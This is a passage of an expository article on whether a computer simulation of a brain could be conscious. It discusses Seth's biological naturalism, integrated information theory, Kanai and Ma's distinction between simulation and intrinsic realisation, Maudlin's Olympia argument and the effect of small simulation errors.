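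Seth starts from a theory of perception called predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. What we perceive is its current best guess. Some predictions concern the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth suggests that emotions and moods, which are central to the experience of being a self, depend on these predictions. This self-regulation extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own parts. A computer doesn't produce itself, and its designers deliberately separate the software from the hardware. Seth doubts that a brain has such a division.

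He also uses an argument from energy, based on Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". An ordinary program can outlive any computer it runs on, because every computer that runs it gets the same results. This consistency requires constant error correction, which takes energy. Brains use very little energy, so if they compute at all, their computations probably depend on the particular tissue that carries them out. A digital computer could still simulate such a brain, but it would perform different computations.

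These arguments give good reasons to think that life shapes human experience and that a simple spiking model would miss some of what matters. The claim that nothing could be conscious without being alive goes further. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) grants that simulated metabolism differs physically from real metabolism, but points out that this alone does not show that biology is necessary, because the simulated process might still perform a similar function. Seth presents his case as a reason for doubt, not a proof, and allows that life might not have to be based on carbon.

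Seth's view is also compatible with the approximability thesis. He finds bold physical versions of the Church–Turing thesis unconvincing, but he accepts that a computer can simulate any mechanism at least approximately. He thinks that even an exact simulation might not be conscious.

### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts form an integrated whole. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the properties IIT requires for consciousness as neither computational nor distinctively biological. To measure integration, one imagines cutting the system in two and works out how much the cut would change the way its present state constrains its possible past and future states. The cut that makes the least difference determines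 the result, written φ for a whole system. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and, according to IIT, the system as a whole has no experience.

For example, φ is zero for any network in which signals travel only forwards, because the later parts never affect the earlier ones. But such a network can produce the same behaviour as one with loops. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) concludes that an unconscious system could do anything a conscious one does, however complex.

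Tononi and Christof Koch apply the theory to simulated brains in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015). They compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The computer has physical causes and effects of its own, but each element of a digital circuit connects directly to only a few others. They therefore expect that the computer would break up into many tiny systems with very little integration, whatever program it ran. A chip-based brain with the right physical connections would be different, and Albantakis writes in *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

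Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, checked this reasoning on systems small enough to analyse. They built a basic stored-program computer and another system from simple units that are either on or off, and the computer simulated the other system perfectly. According to IIT, the two differed in experience despite being functionally equivalent, whatever the simulated system did. The researchers conclude that, under IIT, a computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experience.

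The result is a deduction from IIT, so it is only as well supported as the theory. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that a network with loops and its forward-only counterpart would give the same answers to every question, including questions about what they were experiencing, so no experiment that relies on reports could confirm that only one of them is conscious. Murray Shanahan raises another problem in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), using versions of the gradual replacement argument. If a surgeon replaced a person's neurons one at a time with digital simulations, IIT implies that the person's consciousness would eventually disappear, although they would never notice or report any difference. Defenders of IIT can give the same answer as Block, with the same drawback.

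### Kanai and Ma's definitions

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to work out what a simulated brain would need in order to be more than a description. They distinguish four relations that a machine can have to a brain:

| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer interprets the machine's states as standing for the brain's states. |
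| Implementation | The machine's states match those of a computation and change as it requires, for all inputs and disturbances. |
| Intrinsic realisation | The machine implements the computation, and the states in the match are real divisions within the machine that affect how it responds when someone disturbs it. |
| Duplication | The machine has the same organisation as the brain and is physically made in the same way. |

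Kanai and Ma think that consciousness needs more than external simulation but doesn't need duplication. They argue that if consciousness is computational, it requires intrinsic realisation as well as implementation. The added requirement is meant to exclude states that exist only under an observer's encoding, like those Putnam attributed to a rock.

They illustrate the idea with a system that has two parts, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u and changes by the rules

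x_(t+1) = y_t

y_(t+1) = x_t ⊕ u_t

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and otherwise gives 0. The output is x. If both parts start at 0 and the input is a single 1 followed by 0s, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, because the 1 keeps circulating between the parts.

Three machines could produce these outputs. The first has two registers that pass values back and forth. The second has no loops and uses a fresh pair of parts for each step. The third looks up its output in a table. To hold y at 0 in the first machine, someone only needs to fix one register, and the output stays at 0 from the next step on. In the second, they would have to fix a separate part for every step. In the third, nothing plays the role of y. Only the first machine realises the original system's organisation, although no one could tell the three apart by testing their inputs and outputs.

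Kanai and Ma's main conclusion is that if some conscious property depends only on a system's intrinsic organisation, then any machine that realises the same organisation as a brain has that property too, whether or not people call the machine a simulation. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. A critic therefore can't dismiss a simulated brain merely because it is a simulation, and has to name some relevant structure that it lacks, as biological naturalists and defenders of IIT have each done. Likewise, anyone who claims that a simulated brain is conscious has to show that the computer realises the right organisation.

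Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer could do so. In a typical brain simulation, each neuron's voltage is a number stored in memory. If someone changed that number, the rest of the simulated brain would respond as a real brain would to the same change in voltage, which suggests that the stored numbers are real divisions within the machine. But one stored number affects another only when a processor reads it and does the calculation. Defenders of IIT therefore analyse the circuits and ignore the simulated neurons. Kanai and Ma object that this choice of units also comes from outside the system. They also question IIT's principle that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail, the one with the most integration. However, they have no rule of their own for choosing the level, which they call an open problem. Until someone solves it, their definitions can't show which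 simulations would be conscious.

### Parts that do nothing during a run

Bishop's point that a computer goes through only one sequence of states on any run is harder to dismiss for experience than it was for explanation. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin developed a similar objection with an imaginary machine called Olympia. Olympia replays the steps of one run, but has backup machinery that would take over if the input were different. The backup lets the machine respond correctly to every input and so implement the computation, whereas without it the machine would be only a recording. Yet the backup doesn't move during the actual run, and it is hard to see how a motionless device could determine whether the machine has an experience.

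Kanai and Ma reply that idle parts don't count towards a system's organisation. At every step of the actual run, the two-register machine reads and writes the register that would produce a different response to a different input. Olympia's backup isn't used in the run, so adding it doesn't turn a recording into a realisation. A normal simulation of a brain is like the two-register machine in this respect, because it calculates each state from the previous one.

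### Small errors in a simulated mind

Even a very good simulation would not match a brain exactly. Kanai and Ma allow for this with an extra assumption:

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation

Here L is a fixed number, as in the Lipschitz condition for differential equations. If the assumption holds, we can make the difference in experience as small as we like by making the difference in organisation small enough. The approximability thesis does not imply the assumption, because the thesis only covers errors in a system's states. Kanai and Ma don't argue that the assumption is true. They point out that if tiny physical differences can have large effects on experience, the measure of organisation has to include those differences.

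If functionalism is true, there is some reason to think that an approximate simulation of a brain would have a mind. Noise constantly changes the voltages in a waking brain, and as far as anyone can tell, this doesn't make people lose consciousness. Errors smaller than the noise would therefore probably not determine whether a simulated brain was conscious. They could still change what it thought next, especially if the brain's activity is chaotic. The simulated person might order tea where the original would have ordered coffee, but that wouldn't make them any less of a mind.

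The assumption could fail if consciousness is all or nothing. There may then be a point, perhaps as an anaesthetic takes effect, where an arbitrarily small difference in the brain separates being conscious from being unconscious. No value of L would work there, for the same reason that no program can always tell which way a ball near the top of a ridge will roll. There need not be such a point if consciousness comes in degrees.

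Accuracy matters much less on the other two theories. Findlay and colleagues' computer made no errors, but according to IIT it still did not have the experience of the system it simulated. For a biological naturalist, calculating a neuron's chemistry more precisely doesn't give the computer a metabolism. If IIT is right, a rough copy of a brain with the right physical connections between its chips could have experiences much like ours, while a perfect simulation on an ordinary computer would not.
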